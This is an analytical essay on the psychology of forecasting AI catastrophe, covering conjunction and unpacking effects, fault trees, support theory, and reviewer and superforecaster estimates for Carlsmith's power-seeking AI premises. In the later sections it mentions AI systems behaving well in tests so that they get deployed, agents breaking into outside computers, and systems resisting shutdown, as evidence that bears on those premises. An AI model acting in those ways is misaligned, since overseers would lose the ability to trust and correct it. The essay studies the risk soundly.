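Barbara Mellers, Ralph Hertwig and Daniel Kahneman later ran joint experiments to settle the dispute, with Mellers as referee. In *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (2001), they reported that phrasing the question in frequencies did not remove the error on its own. The error disappeared when they also cut the irrelevant statements from the list and used less ambiguous wording. Other researchers can therefore reproduce the effect, but its size depends heavily on how they ask the question. Tversky and Kahneman say they designed their problems to provoke the error, so the 85% doesn't measure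 how often people make it in ordinary life.

Nobody can count how many civilizations out of 100 survive the arrival of powerful AI, although a forecaster can try to imagine 100 worlds like ours. It is easier to ask for the parts before the whole, which halved the errors in the health survey. A list of premises works in a similar way.

### The forecasters and Poland

The experiment closest to AI forecasting took place in July 1982 at a congress on forecasting in Istanbul. The 115 participants were mostly professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked the other group for the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. The geometric mean estimates were 0.14% for the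 suspension and 0.47% for the invasion plus suspension, so adding a requirement more than tripled the estimate.

This result comes from one sample at one conference, but two other questions in the same research showed the same pattern. Students estimated a 2.2% chance of a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people, and a 3.1% chance of such a flood caused by a California earthquake. The forecasters estimated a 0.22% chance of a 30% fall in American oil consumption, and a 0.36% chance when the description included a dramatic rise in prices.

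Each forecaster saw only one version. As the essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out, that rules out the objection that people took the plain event to mean "suspension but no invasion". Another possible explanation is that forecasters who read only about the suspension didn't think of Poland, while the invasion version reminded the others of a way a suspension could happen. If so, 0.47% could be the more thoughtful estimate and 0.14% the mistake. The oil question fits this explanation. Tversky and Kahneman suspect the effect was smaller there because a big fall in consumption already brings high prices to mind.

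A takeover story could raise a reader's estimate in the same two ways. It may show her a route she had overlooked, which is a good reason to worry more, or it may persuade her only because it is coherent. An experimenter could tell these apart by asking her afterward for the probability of catastrophe by any route. If the story showed her a route she had overlooked, that probability should rise too, and it should be at least as high as the probability she gives the story.

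Stating a motive seems to be especially effective at raising probability estimates. Tversky and Kahneman described a secretive businessman under police investigation and had students rank possible findings by likelihood. When one finding was that he had killed an employee, 23% of students ranked it as more likely than that he was a drug addict. When the finding was that he had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police, 50% did. The drug company story also gives its AI system a motive for hiding, because the engineers would otherwise retrain it. That motive is part of the argument, but it could raise a reader's estimate even if the reader has no idea whether such systems would have it.

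### Listing the routes to an event

A reader who instead gets a list of the ways something can go wrong may forget that the list is incomplete. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, studied this with a fault tree, a diagram that breaks a failure down into its possible causes. Theirs showed reasons why a car fails to start. The full version had six branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems and mischief) plus "all other problems". Some people saw a version with three branches missing, and everyone estimated how many failures out of 100 each category caused.

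If people had allowed for the missing branches, they would have assigned those failures to "all other problems". The table gives the results as later reported in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980). The last column shows the total that people who saw the full tree gave to the missing branches and "all other problems".

| Group | Missing branches | Given to "all other problems" | Expected |
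|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 14% | 47% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 23% | 61% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 22% | 44% |

The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average and still got only halfway to the expected figure. A second study by the same team replicated the result with ordinary participants and found that people who saw a shortened tree also thought a starting failure of any kind was less likely. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* describes later experiments in which people who knew more about the subject made a smaller error but still did not adjust completely.

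Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested forgetting alongside two other possible explanations: that the categories are ambiguous and that people trust the diagram. A student may reasonably assume that whoever drew the tree included the main causes. Readers of an argument about AI may extend the same trust to its author. Cappelen and colleagues expect the survival stories missing from their list to matter little, much as people who saw shortened trees assigned little probability to the missing causes.

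Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler put forward a general theory of such effects in *Support Theory* (1994). They propose that people judge the probability of a description of an event, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has some amount of support, written s, which is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability of A rather than B is

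s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Replacing a general description with a list of specific ways it could happen, called unpacking, tends to increase its support. If "AI catastrophe" has a support of 2 for some reader and "no catastrophe" has 8, she gives catastrophe a 2 in 10, or 20%, chance. If a list of routes to catastrophe raises the 2 to 4, her estimate rises to 33%. If a list of ways to survive instead raises the 8 to 14, her estimate falls to 12.5%. She may have learned no new facts in either case.

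In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, people put the chance that a death was due to natural causes at 58%. Others judged these causes separately and gave 22% to heart disease, 18% to cancer and 33% to other natural causes, which adds up to 73%. Under their theory, the gap should be larger for probabilities than for frequencies, as Gigerenzer would expect.

The theory has done worse when people read a list and give one estimate for the whole. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, found that listing typical examples made no difference, while listing atypical ones lowered the estimate. Students in related research thought death from "asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause" less likely than death from a natural cause, although the two are the same. *Diversity Effects in Probability Judgment* suggests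 this happens because the listed examples can replace the ones people would have thought of themselves. Someone who reads about asthma and the flu may not think of heart disease.

Redden and Frederick (2011), in *Unpacking Unpacking*, found in six studies that listing the possibilities an event includes can often make it seem less likely, especially when people already have those details in mind. They attribute this to the longer description being harder to process, which people take as a sign that the event is unlikely. Macchi, Osherson and Krantz, in *A note on superadditive probability judgment*, describe conditions in which people's separate estimates for a complete set of possibilities add up to less than 1, rather than more.

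Attaching a probability to each route can make the overall event seem less likely. In another set of experiments, people learned that everyone had a 58% chance of catching an infection from a flea bite, and some of them also saw small percentages for each of seven kinds of flea. Those who saw the breakdown judged the infection less likely on average. Much of the effect came from a minority who gave very low answers, apparently because they missed the 58% or averaged the small numbers instead of adding them. The effect disappeared when people first did a practice problem that required the same addition. An author who lists eight routes to AI catastrophe at 3% each should probably also state the total.

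The prediction that a list of routes raises estimates therefore holds best when people judge each route separately and somebody adds up the answers. When people make a single overall judgment, the effect depends on which routes are listed. That makes it hard to predict for AI, since nobody has seen a typical AI catastrophe. Readers may already have a robot uprising from a film in mind, and a list that starts with a doomsday cult or a slow decline of political institutions could easily lower their estimates.

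### Splitting an event into required steps

Each premise in an argument for catastrophe is also a point where the argument can fail, so four premises give four ways for catastrophe not to happen. Under support theory, listing them should increase support for the view that it won't happen and lower the estimate of its probability. The theory therefore suggests that people judge an event more likely when it is split into alternative routes and less likely when it is split into required steps.

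There is decent evidence that splitting an argument into steps lowers people's estimates of its conclusion. Tversky and Kahneman cite earlier experiments in which people generally judged a combination to be more probable than the product of their own estimates for its parts, so multiplying those estimates would give a lower answer than judging the whole. In research on how people revise causal beliefs, participants who saw the same data judged the link between two variables to be weaker when they knew about a mechanism between them.

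Events with known probabilities can show which answer is better. In Maya Bar-Hillel's *On the Subjective Probability of Compound Events* (1973), people could bet on drawing a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles were red, or on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, putting each marble back before the next draw. Most preferred the seven draws, although their chance of winning was only 48% (0.9⁷). Most also preferred the single 50% draw to a bet on getting red at least once in seven draws from a bag that was 10% red, which wins 52% of the time.

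People therefore seem to overrate long chains of likely steps and underrate events that can happen in many unlikely ways. The result about chains supports Carlsmith's reason for listing premises, since multiplying the probabilities would have corrected the mistake. The result about many chances supports Lifland's view that readers picture one or a few AI systems when the question is whether anyone will ever deploy a dangerous one. But the marble bets don't test the hard part of the multiple-stage fallacy. Each draw is independent and has a known probability, so bettors don't have to imagine what the world would be like after six successes.

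The experiments also help explain how the same sequence of events can produce opposite results. In a story, the steps appear connected and readers don't have to judge them until the end, whereas a list of premises gives readers a reason to pause and doubt each step. Whether readers judge the steps separately may matter more than how many there are.

### Imagining an outcome

Stories also lead people to picture the outcome, which can make it seem more likely even without an argument. John Carroll tested this with the 1976 American presidential election in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978). People who imagined Jimmy Carter winning thought his victory more likely than people who imagined Gerald Ford winning did. Carroll found a similar effect with a college football team's coming season. Asking people to explain the imagined outcome as well did not increase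 the effect.

Derek Koehler reviewed this and related research in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991). He concluded that any task that makes people temporarily treat a hypothesis as true will increase their confidence in it. They start to see the problem from that point of view, interpret the evidence to fit the hypothesis and look for more evidence that supports it. Considering an alternative can counteract this, which is one reason to read a story of survival alongside a story of takeover.

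Carroll's participants imagined an event and then estimated the chance of that same event. Zhao and colleagues' students supposed an election result in one state and then estimated Clinton's chances in another, and their estimates hardly changed. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because people may become more confident in whatever they imagine and still fail to work out what else would follow from it. If so, supposing that premise 1 is true could make a reader too confident in premise 1 without helping her much to judge premise 2.

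Imagining an event can also make it seem less likely. Steven Sherman and colleagues (1985), in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, told students about a disease said to be spreading on campus. When the symptoms were easy to imagine, such as headaches and muscle aches, students who pictured having the disease thought they were more likely to catch it. When the symptoms were hard to imagine, such as an inflamed liver, picturing the disease made it seem less likely. This seems to be the imagination experiment most relevant to AI. A locked-out engineer is easy to picture, but a superintelligence acting through technology that nobody has invented is hard to picture, so an author who asks readers to imagine it may reassure them.

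Psychologists usually explain these effects by the availability heuristic, the habit of judging an event as likely if examples come easily to mind. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, students estimated that four pages of a novel would contain about 13 seven-letter words ending in "ing", but about 5 seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter. Every word in the first group also belongs to the second, but the "ing" ending makes words much easier to think of.

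Slovic and colleagues found signs of the same habit in estimates of 41 causes of death. People thought homicide killed about as many Americans as strokes did, although strokes killed about 11 times as many. Their estimates also tracked the number of deaths reported in two newspapers, even after the researchers controlled for the true frequencies. This is a correlation, and Slovic and colleagues admit that newspapers may be reporting what people already care about. They also suggest that merely discussing an unlikely hazard could make it seem riskier, whatever the evidence. They give the example of scientists who raised remote dangers of genetic engineering in the 1970s and soon regretted it, but this anecdote doesn't test the idea.

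### Stories against statistics

In *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (2000), Melanie Green and Timothy Brock reported four experiments on readers' absorption in a story, which they call transportation. Some used a story about a psychiatric patient who kills a girl at a shopping mall. The more absorbed readers were, the more their beliefs afterward agreed with the story. In an experiment with 69 people, absorbed readers also found fewer passages that seemed false. Labeling a story as fact or fiction generally made no difference.

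Most of this evidence is correlational, and readers who already agree with a story may find it easier to get absorbed. To address this, Green and Brock used reading instructions in the last experiment to make some of the 258 participants less absorbed, and those readers agreed less with the story. But all the participants read a story, so the experiments don't show that a story is more persuasive than a plain argument.

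Stories aren't reliably more persuasive than statistics. *Comparing the Persuasiveness of Narrative and Statistical Evidence Using Meta-Analysis* (Mike Allen and Raymond Preiss, 1997) pooled earlier experiments and found a small advantage for statistics. *The Differential Impact of Statistical and Narrative Evidence on Beliefs, Attitude, and Intention* (Simone Zebregs and colleagues, 2015) found that statistics had more effect on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more effect on intentions. A story about an AI takeover might likewise move readers to act without changing their stated probabilities much.

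Traci Freling and colleagues (2020) reviewed 61 studies in *When Poignant Stories Outweigh Cold Hard Facts*. They found that statistics are usually more persuasive than stories, but that stories are more persuasive when people are emotionally engaged, for example because a threat is severe or could affect them personally. Human extinction is both kinds of threat. However, a list of premises isn't a statistic, and it may be less persuasive than either a good story or a good statistic.

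Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson (1982), in *Stalking the Elusive "Vividness" Effect*, reviewed the laboratory research and found that vivid presentation by itself mostly had no effect on judgments. They suggested that it may matter when vivid and dull information compete for attention, which rarely happens in a laboratory, where participants read whatever they are given. Rebecca Collins and colleagues (1988), in *The Vividness Effect: Elusive or Illusory?*, found that colorful messages were no more persuasive than dull ones, although people expected them to be. Critics who assume that dramatic AI scenarios must be swaying their readers could be making the same mistake.

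### Whether splitting makes estimates more accurate

In *Judgmental Decomposition: When Does It Work?* (1994), Donald MacGregor and Scott Armstrong tested whether people estimate a quantity more accurately when they split it into parts. For example, someone estimating how many haircuts Americans pay for in a year can guess the total directly, or can multiply the population by the number of haircuts per person. They first reanalyzed two earlier studies and found that splitting had improved accuracy on nine problems where the answer was extreme and very uncertain, but not on six others. They then collected 1,078 estimates from 280 people on ten new problems and found the same pattern. When the answer was not extreme and uncertain, splitting often made the estimates worse.

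This makes sense if people know the parts better than the whole. A direct guess at the number of haircuts could be wrong by a factor of 100, but hardly anyone is that wrong about the population or how often people get a haircut. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate of running costs is similar, because it breaks an obscure quantity into claims about brains and hardware that specialists have studied. But there is little reason to think anyone can judge the fast-learning step, to which they assign 40%, better than the forecast as a whole.

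Max Henrion and colleagues (1993), however, found in *Divide and Conquer?* that splitting a problem did not make people's probability estimates for different values of an unknown quantity more accurate or better calibrated. Tversky and Kahneman still think decomposition gives some protection against conjunction errors, and the health survey supports them. But someone who avoids those errors can still be badly wrong about every premise.

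Most of these experiments measure consistency rather than accuracy, so experimenters can run the same tests on unprecedented events such as AI catastrophe, although the size of the effects may be quite different. The expected 47% in the fault-tree study came from other students' estimates, not from repair records, and the forecasters' two averages were inconsistent whatever the true chance of a diplomatic crisis. If one group of readers gives catastrophe by any route an average probability of 5% after a list of premises, and another gives it 15% after a story, at least one average is wrong, but working out which would take evidence about AI.

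## Carlsmith's six premises judged by reviewers and superforecasters

Twelve reviewers and a group of superforecasters, people who had forecast accurately in earlier tournaments, studied Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI and assigned probabilities to its premises. Their task was closer to what a careful reader of an AI risk argument does than the task in the earlier experiments, where most participants spent a few minutes on a short problem.

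All six premises concern the period up to 2070, and each is conditional on the earlier ones being true. The percentages are Carlsmith's own, from 2021.

1. Timelines (65%): it becomes possible and affordable to build "APS" systems, which are advanced, planning and strategically aware. They beat the best humans at some tasks that bring real power today, such as science, strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans, using a fairly accurate model of what gaining and keeping power over people would achieve.
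2. Incentives (80%): there are strong incentives to build and deploy APS systems.
3. Alignment difficulty (40%): it is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways, in any situation they meet once deployed, than to build ones that will but still look attractive to deploy.
4. High-impact failures (65%): some deployed APS systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
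5. Disempowerment (40%): this grows until roughly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. Catastrophe (95%): that loss of power is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith's probabilities for the six premises multiply to about 5%. He did not consider this figure stable. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. His estimates and those of the people who responded to him date from 2021 to 2023, so they are evidence of how people judge a long argument but a poor guide to the risk today.

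### Twelve reviewers

The reviewers' totals run from 0.00002% to more than 77%. The table leaves out two of the twelve reviewers, Nate Soares and one who is anonymous. Soares, who gave the highest total, mainly answered the three-premise version. The anonymous reviewer gave a total below 0.001% but may have misread the last premise.

| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Total |
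|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Anonymous | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none given | 2% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
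| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |

The philosopher David Thorstad's overall probability is more than 200,000 times smaller than Carlsmith's. Two premises account for most of the gap. His probability for alignment difficulty is 400 times smaller than Carlsmith's, and his probability for disempowerment is 80 times smaller. He gives the timelines premise a slightly higher probability than Carlsmith does.

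The estimates for alignment difficulty and disempowerment also have the widest ranges in the table, but only because of Thorstad. Without his estimates, those two premises each vary by a factor of about five, while timelines and high-impact failures vary by a factor of nine or more.

Reviewers can also reach similar totals for different reasons, as Leopold Aschenbrenner (0.5%) and Ben Garfinkel (0.4%) do. Aschenbrenner gives the same probabilities as Carlsmith for incentives, alignment difficulty and high-impact failures. His total is a tenth of Carlsmith's because he expects APS systems later, thinks people would find it relatively easy to correct systems that misbehave, and suspects that any uncorrected ones would have only subtly wrong values, which might even be better than human ones. Garfinkel is less optimistic about what would follow a failure, but he thinks developers may find it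 easy to select for systems that don't seek power. Raising the probability of alignment difficulty to 100% would increase Garfinkel's total almost sevenfold and Aschenbrenner's two and a half times.

The anonymous reviewer in the table and the philosopher David Wallace disagree even more about the premises, though both give a total of 2%. The reviewer thinks APS systems are very likely by 2070, but expects early warnings and corrections to prevent high-impact failures. Wallace thinks such failures are almost certain if the earlier premises hold, but gives APS systems only a 10% chance of arriving by 2070. If somebody built one next year, Wallace's total would rise to about 17%, and the reviewer's only to about 2.5%.

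Some of the agreement on individual premises may come from Carlsmith's own numbers, since the reviewers were commenting on a report that contained them. Four of the ten reviewers in the table gave exactly his 80% for incentives. They may have reached that figure independently, or they may have started from his and seen no reason to change it.

### The superforecasters

The superforecasters make a useful comparison because they earned the title by being accurate, usually on subjects other than AI. Open Philanthropy, which employed Carlsmith, recommended a $231,000 contract with the forecasting company Good Judgment to have them review his report. Carlsmith published the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*

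The forecasters first worked alone, then discussed the questions as a team on an online platform, where other superforecasters joined in. Everyone could revise their forecasts one last time in May 2023. The group's figure for each question is the median of everyone's latest forecast.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% |
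| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters find the first three premises, on timelines, incentives and alignment difficulty, more likely than Carlsmith does. Their estimates for these multiply to 42%, and his to 21%. But the remaining three multiply to 0.5% for them and 25% for him, so they think catastrophe is about fifty times less likely than he does if the first three premises hold. They differ most on disempowerment, where their estimate is an eighth of his.

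Carlsmith considers the catastrophe premise largely a matter of ethics, so he was less inclined to defer to the superforecasters about it. That seems right, since being good at predicting elections doesn't make someone an authority on whether permanent rule by machines would be a tragedy. But the effect on the result is modest, since replacing their 40% with his 95% would a little more than double the product of their medians.

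Carlsmith says he has lowered his estimate slightly in response. He didn't lower it further because the written reviews hadn't persuaded him, he wasn't sure how far to trust the superforecasters on questions about distant decades, and he had already assumed that many thoughtful people would give lower numbers than his. Some experts in a larger forecasting project, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, were similarly unmoved. But Carlsmith concedes that he had to lower his estimate a little, because if higher numbers from the superforecasters would have made him more confident, lower numbers should make him less so.

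Some of the premises are also loosely worded. One superforecaster submitted two sets of forecasts because "strategic awareness" could mean two things, and Carlsmith averaged them. Carlsmith doesn't think his premises are precise enough for a prediction market, though he adds that being too precise can artificially exclude relevant scenarios.

The superforecasters also answered a single question, not split into steps, about how likely it is that loss of control over artificial general intelligence (AGI) will cause human extinction or drastically curtail humanity's potential by 2200, if AGI exists by 2070. Their median answer was 6%. The corresponding figure from the six-premise argument, if APS systems arrive by 2070, is only a little over 1%, which is their overall estimate of 1% divided by the 80% they gave the timelines premise.

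This fivefold difference may not be due to splitting alone, because the undivided question allows an extra 130 years and includes catastrophes that don't come through the steps Carlsmith lists. It also assumes AGI rather than APS systems, and the superforecasters put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 40%, half their figure for APS systems. Carlsmith wonders whether the definitions differ enough to justify that gap. A fair test of splitting would keep the date, the technology and the outcome the same and change only the number of steps.

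### When the total differs from the product

The superforecasters' median probabilities for the six premises multiply to about 0.2%, a fifth of the 1% they gave for all six together. This gap can arise even when every forecaster multiplies correctly, although it looks like the bias that Soares and Yudkowsky warn about.

Suppose three forecasters judge two premises. Ann gives 20% and 90%, Ben gives 90% and 20%, and Carla gives 20% to both. Multiplying each person's answers gives 18%, 18% and 4%, so the median result is 18%. But the median for each premise is 20%, and multiplying those medians gives 4%. The results can differ even when nobody has made a mistake, because the median for one premise can come from a different person than the median for the next. The product of the medians may therefore not match any one forecaster's views.

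The gap goes the other way for the nine reviewers in the table, besides Carlsmith himself, who gave a number for all six premises. Their median answers to the six premises multiply to 9.6%, but the median of their individual products is only 3.5%. The superforecasters' gap therefore isn't good evidence that multiplication gives low answers, since the same reasoning applied to these reviewers would suggest that it gives high ones.

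To detect the bias, we need to compare the product of one person's premise probabilities with the same person's direct estimate. The superforecasters' survey described the multiple-stage objection, then asked whether multiplying gave a significantly different answer from the one they would have given directly, and in which direction. *Superforecasting the premises* gives the wording of this question but no tally of the answers. One superforecaster gave the six premises 80%, 90%, 37.5%, 37.5%, 0.1% and 0.1%, and an overall figure of 0.000009%. That is almost exactly the product, which suggests that this forecaster calculated the total and never estimated it separately.

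The earlier reviewers mostly seem to have done the same. Nine of the ten in the table gave totals that match the product of their numbers, allowing for rounding. The exception is Daniel Kokotajlo, who was worried about the multiple-stage fallacy. His numbers multiply to 44%, but he gave a total of 65%. His total could also include catastrophes that don't satisfy every premise, so the fallacy probably accounts for only part of the 21-point difference. Eli Lifland, for comparison, gave 30% for the six premises and 35–40% for any existential catastrophe involving AI.

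*Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* includes the figures behind Soares's own drop from 77% with three premises to 69% with six. He gave 85% for timelines both times. With three premises, he gave 95% each to alignment difficulty and to the claim that deployed systems would then cause a catastrophe. With six, he split the first of these into incentives (100%) and alignment difficulty (90%), and the second into three premises (95%, 95% and 100%). Each 95% estimate therefore became about 90%, which accounts for the 8-point drop.

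This is weak evidence of a bias, because Soares had predicted the drop before he chose the numbers, and he chose them quickly, in steps of 5 points. If he had any doubt about a premise, he could give it at most 95%, and each extra premise he doubted would lower the total.

Carlsmith's own estimates for the two versions differ slightly in the opposite direction. His figures for high-impact failures, disempowerment and catastrophe multiply to 25%, but he gave 20% to the single premise that replaces them in the short version. That premise doesn't assume strong incentives to build APS systems, which may explain some of the difference.

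If Kokotajlo and Soares are right about themselves, splitting the argument into premises reduced Kokotajlo's total by about a third and Soares's by about a tenth. These effects are small compared with the differences between the reviewers, and they can't explain why Kokotajlo's product is still about a hundred times Garfinkel's. The effect could be larger for people who start out doubtful, because they have to imagine being wrong several times in a row.

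### What the reviewers' answers have in common

Reviewers who think alignment is hard also tend to think that failures would lead to disempowerment. Across the ten reviewers in the table, not counting Carlsmith, the rank correlation between their estimates for those two premises is about 0.8, where 1 would mean the reviewers fall in the same order on both. Wallace is the main exception.

One defender of the multiple-stage objection calculated the correlation between every pair of premises and found more positive correlations than expected by chance. But he warned readers to put almost no trust in the test. It treats the correlations as independent, which they aren't, and he had to assign some of Soares's answers to premises that Soares hadn't judged separately. A non-random sample of a dozen people also can't show much.

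He suggests the pattern comes from general beliefs that affect several premises at once. Someone who expects technology to advance in sudden jumps may think alignment methods will stop working without warning and that a misbehaving system could quickly become too powerful to stop. A skeptic who assumes for the sake of argument that alignment is hard, but still expects gradual progress, may therefore give disempowerment too low a probability.

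Thorstad's numbers are a clear example. His estimate for disempowerment assumes that all the earlier premises are true, which has about a 1 in 22,000 chance by his own figures. If something that unlikely happened, most people should wonder whether they had misunderstood AI, yet he gives disempowerment only a 0.5% chance. He could reply that he doubts humanity would lose power permanently, and that the earlier premises don't make permanent loss more likely. Even raising his 0.5% to Carlsmith's 40% would leave his total below 0.002%. His total is low mainly because he gives alignment difficulty only 0.1%, so a critic should start with that estimate.

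The correlation alone can't show that anyone failed to condition properly, because two people may have different general beliefs for good reasons and still disagree after each has fully imagined the earlier premises coming true. A better test would be to ask doubters for a probability of disempowerment before and after they spend time writing out how alignment turned out to be hard.

### Mixing different people's answers

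A health economist used Carlsmith's structure to argue that the risk is probably lower than most people in the field think, in an entry to a contest run by the Future Fund, a grantmaker backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The economist surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom called themselves experts. The survey dropped the 2070 deadline and separated AI that escapes human control from AI that people deliberately use to destroy humanity. The answers implied an 18.7% risk from the first kind alone, if one ignored how widely they varied.

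The economist then had a computer pick one respondent's answer to the first question at random, another's to the second, and so on, and multiply the answers. The geometric mean of 5,000 runs was about 1.6%, and roughly half the runs gave less than 3%. The mean was calculated from odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) rather than probabilities, but this makes little difference when probabilities are low.

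The results bunch at the low end because the probabilities are multiplied and none can exceed 100%. If one of the answers drawn is 10%, it divides the total by ten, and later answers can at best leave the total unchanged. This part of the argument is correct, and it means that most of the probability of catastrophe may come from a minority of cases where every step is likely.

A commenter objected that the method ignores the correlation between each person's answers. Suppose a survey has two respondents, one who gives 10% to each of the six premises and one who gives 99% to each. Their own totals are one in a million and 94%. If a computer picks one of the two at random for each premise, 63 out of 64 runs on average will include at least one 10% and so give a total below 10%. Only the remaining run will give 94%, although half the respondents hold that view.

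Mixing respondents' answers would be reasonable if people's errors on different premises were unrelated, because each run would then represent a combination of views that somebody could well hold. It is less reasonable if people differ in how they think AI works as a whole. The economist found more correlations than chance would produce, but thought they were too weak to overturn the conclusion. To check this, the economist multiplied each respondent's own answers without mixing.

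| How the answers are combined | Geometric mean | Simple mean |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's own answers | 2.3% | 17.3% |
| Answers mixed at random | 1.6% | 9.6% |

Mixing different people's answers lowers the geometric mean by about a third and the simple mean by almost half. The choice of mean matters much more, since the simple mean is over seven times the geometric mean when each person's answers are kept together.

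The simple mean seems to be the right way to estimate the chance of catastrophe. If each of the 5,000 runs is equally likely to describe the real world, that chance is the average of their risks, or 9.6%. The few very dangerous worlds raise this average, as they should, since about 5% of the runs have a risk of 50% or more. The geometric mean, 1.6%, describes a typical run better than it describes the overall risk. It is better suited to combining the considered opinions of several forecasters. A commenter who usually favors it, citing two large tests, recommends the simple mean for models that can't all be true.

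The survey also asked for a direct estimate of the overall risk, which on average was roughly equal to the estimate from multiplying the probabilities of the steps. Respondents may have made the two match because they filled in both on the same form, but this group showed no sign of a large bias from multiplying.

### Updating one premise at a time

To update these estimates, a reader can ask which premise new evidence concerns. The timelines premise is the easiest to start with. A system that does well in science or engineering is evidence for the "advanced" part of an APS system, but the premise also requires planning and strategic awareness, which a high test score may not show. If the timelines premise became certain and the other probabilities stayed the same, Carlsmith's original estimate would rise from 5% to about 8%, and Aschenbrenner's from 0.5% to about 2%. The superforecasters'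 1% estimate would barely change, because they already thought APS systems were likely.

Evidence about incentives would come from what companies build and customers buy. Carlsmith mainly doubted the incentives because collections of specialized systems, none of which plans with an understanding of power, might do most of the work just as well. Strong sales of AI agents that plan over long periods would reduce this doubt, but they wouldn't show that such agents are hard to align.

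For alignment difficulty, the most relevant finding would be that systems behave well in tests in order to be deployed. Carlsmith thought this was possible but wasn't sure how common it would be, especially with developers looking out for it. If researchers catch a system doing it, they learn that training can produce this behavior and that a test can detect it, so the estimate should rise less than if they discovered the behavior after the system had passed every test. Whether the developer then deployed the system anyway would also matter, because the premise depends partly on how attractive a misaligned system looks to the people in charge.

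Incidents in which AI agents break into outside computers without permission are harder to match to Carlsmith's premises. They are evidence that developers fail to control what their agents do, which bears on alignment difficulty and, less directly, on high-impact failures. But an agent may break in to finish a task it was given, without the general drive for power that Carlsmith's argument requires. The agents may also have been undergoing tests, whereas his premise is about deployed systems. And the damage would usually fall far short of his trillion-dollar threshold, which is about six times the $160 billion (in 2021 dollars) that he notes Hurricane Katrina cost.

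How people respond to such an incident may be more informative than the incident itself. Carlsmith's first reason for doubting that high-impact failures would occur was that he expected a good number of "warning shots", smaller failures that alert people to the danger. For his premise to come true, people have to respond inadequately to these warnings. It would be some evidence against high-impact failures if developers responded to a break-in by withholding the system until they had fixed the problem, and evidence for them if developers apologized and carried on.

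Soares expected civilization to squander any warning it got. He pointed to the coronavirus pandemic, which cost about ten trillion dollars, and bet that governments still wouldn't ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling but thought nuclear power was a counterexample, since the much smaller disasters at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island had provoked a strong public reaction. He also imagined an AI system crashing the financial system and killing 50 million people before anyone could stop it, and predicted that this would lead to research bans and threats of war against countries that broke them. Soares agreed that such a disaster might be enough, but he didn't expect one because he thinks few systems would be capable of so much damage without also being capable of killing everyone.

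That disagreement affects how to interpret the absence of large accidents. Carlsmith thinks systems would probably cause escalating damage before they threatened everyone, so years of deployment with only small incidents would be somewhat reassuring. For Soares, those years would mean very little, because he expects AI to go quickly from too weak to do a trillion dollars of damage to too strong to stop. In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith said he was thinking about revising his figure for disempowerment to reflect a closer link between the two levels of damage.

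The superforecasters' 5% for disempowerment therefore affects their total most, and ordinary incidents test it least. A small break-in that engineers end within a day shows that people can stop a weak system, which nobody in the dispute denies. Systems that resist being shut down would provide more useful evidence, especially if stopping them takes longer as they become more capable. No incident can test the catastrophe premise, because people who agree about everything an AI system has done can still disagree about whether a future under its control would be worth having.

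## Forecasters who searched for the source of their disagreement

Carlsmith could see that the superforecasters disagreed with him most about disempowerment, but he couldn't tell from their numbers what would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, has worked on that problem since 2022. In later projects, it asked people to look for cruxes, which are claims whose resolution would change someone's view of the main question. Splitting up a dispute about the risk should eventually bring two people closer if they disagree because they expect different things in the next few years. Otherwise, it may only show them where they differ.

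### The persuasion tournament

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Superforecasters and specialists in risks such as AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats made forecasts in several stages, explained their reasoning and discussed it with each other. The organizers gave them incentives to share their most persuasive arguments.

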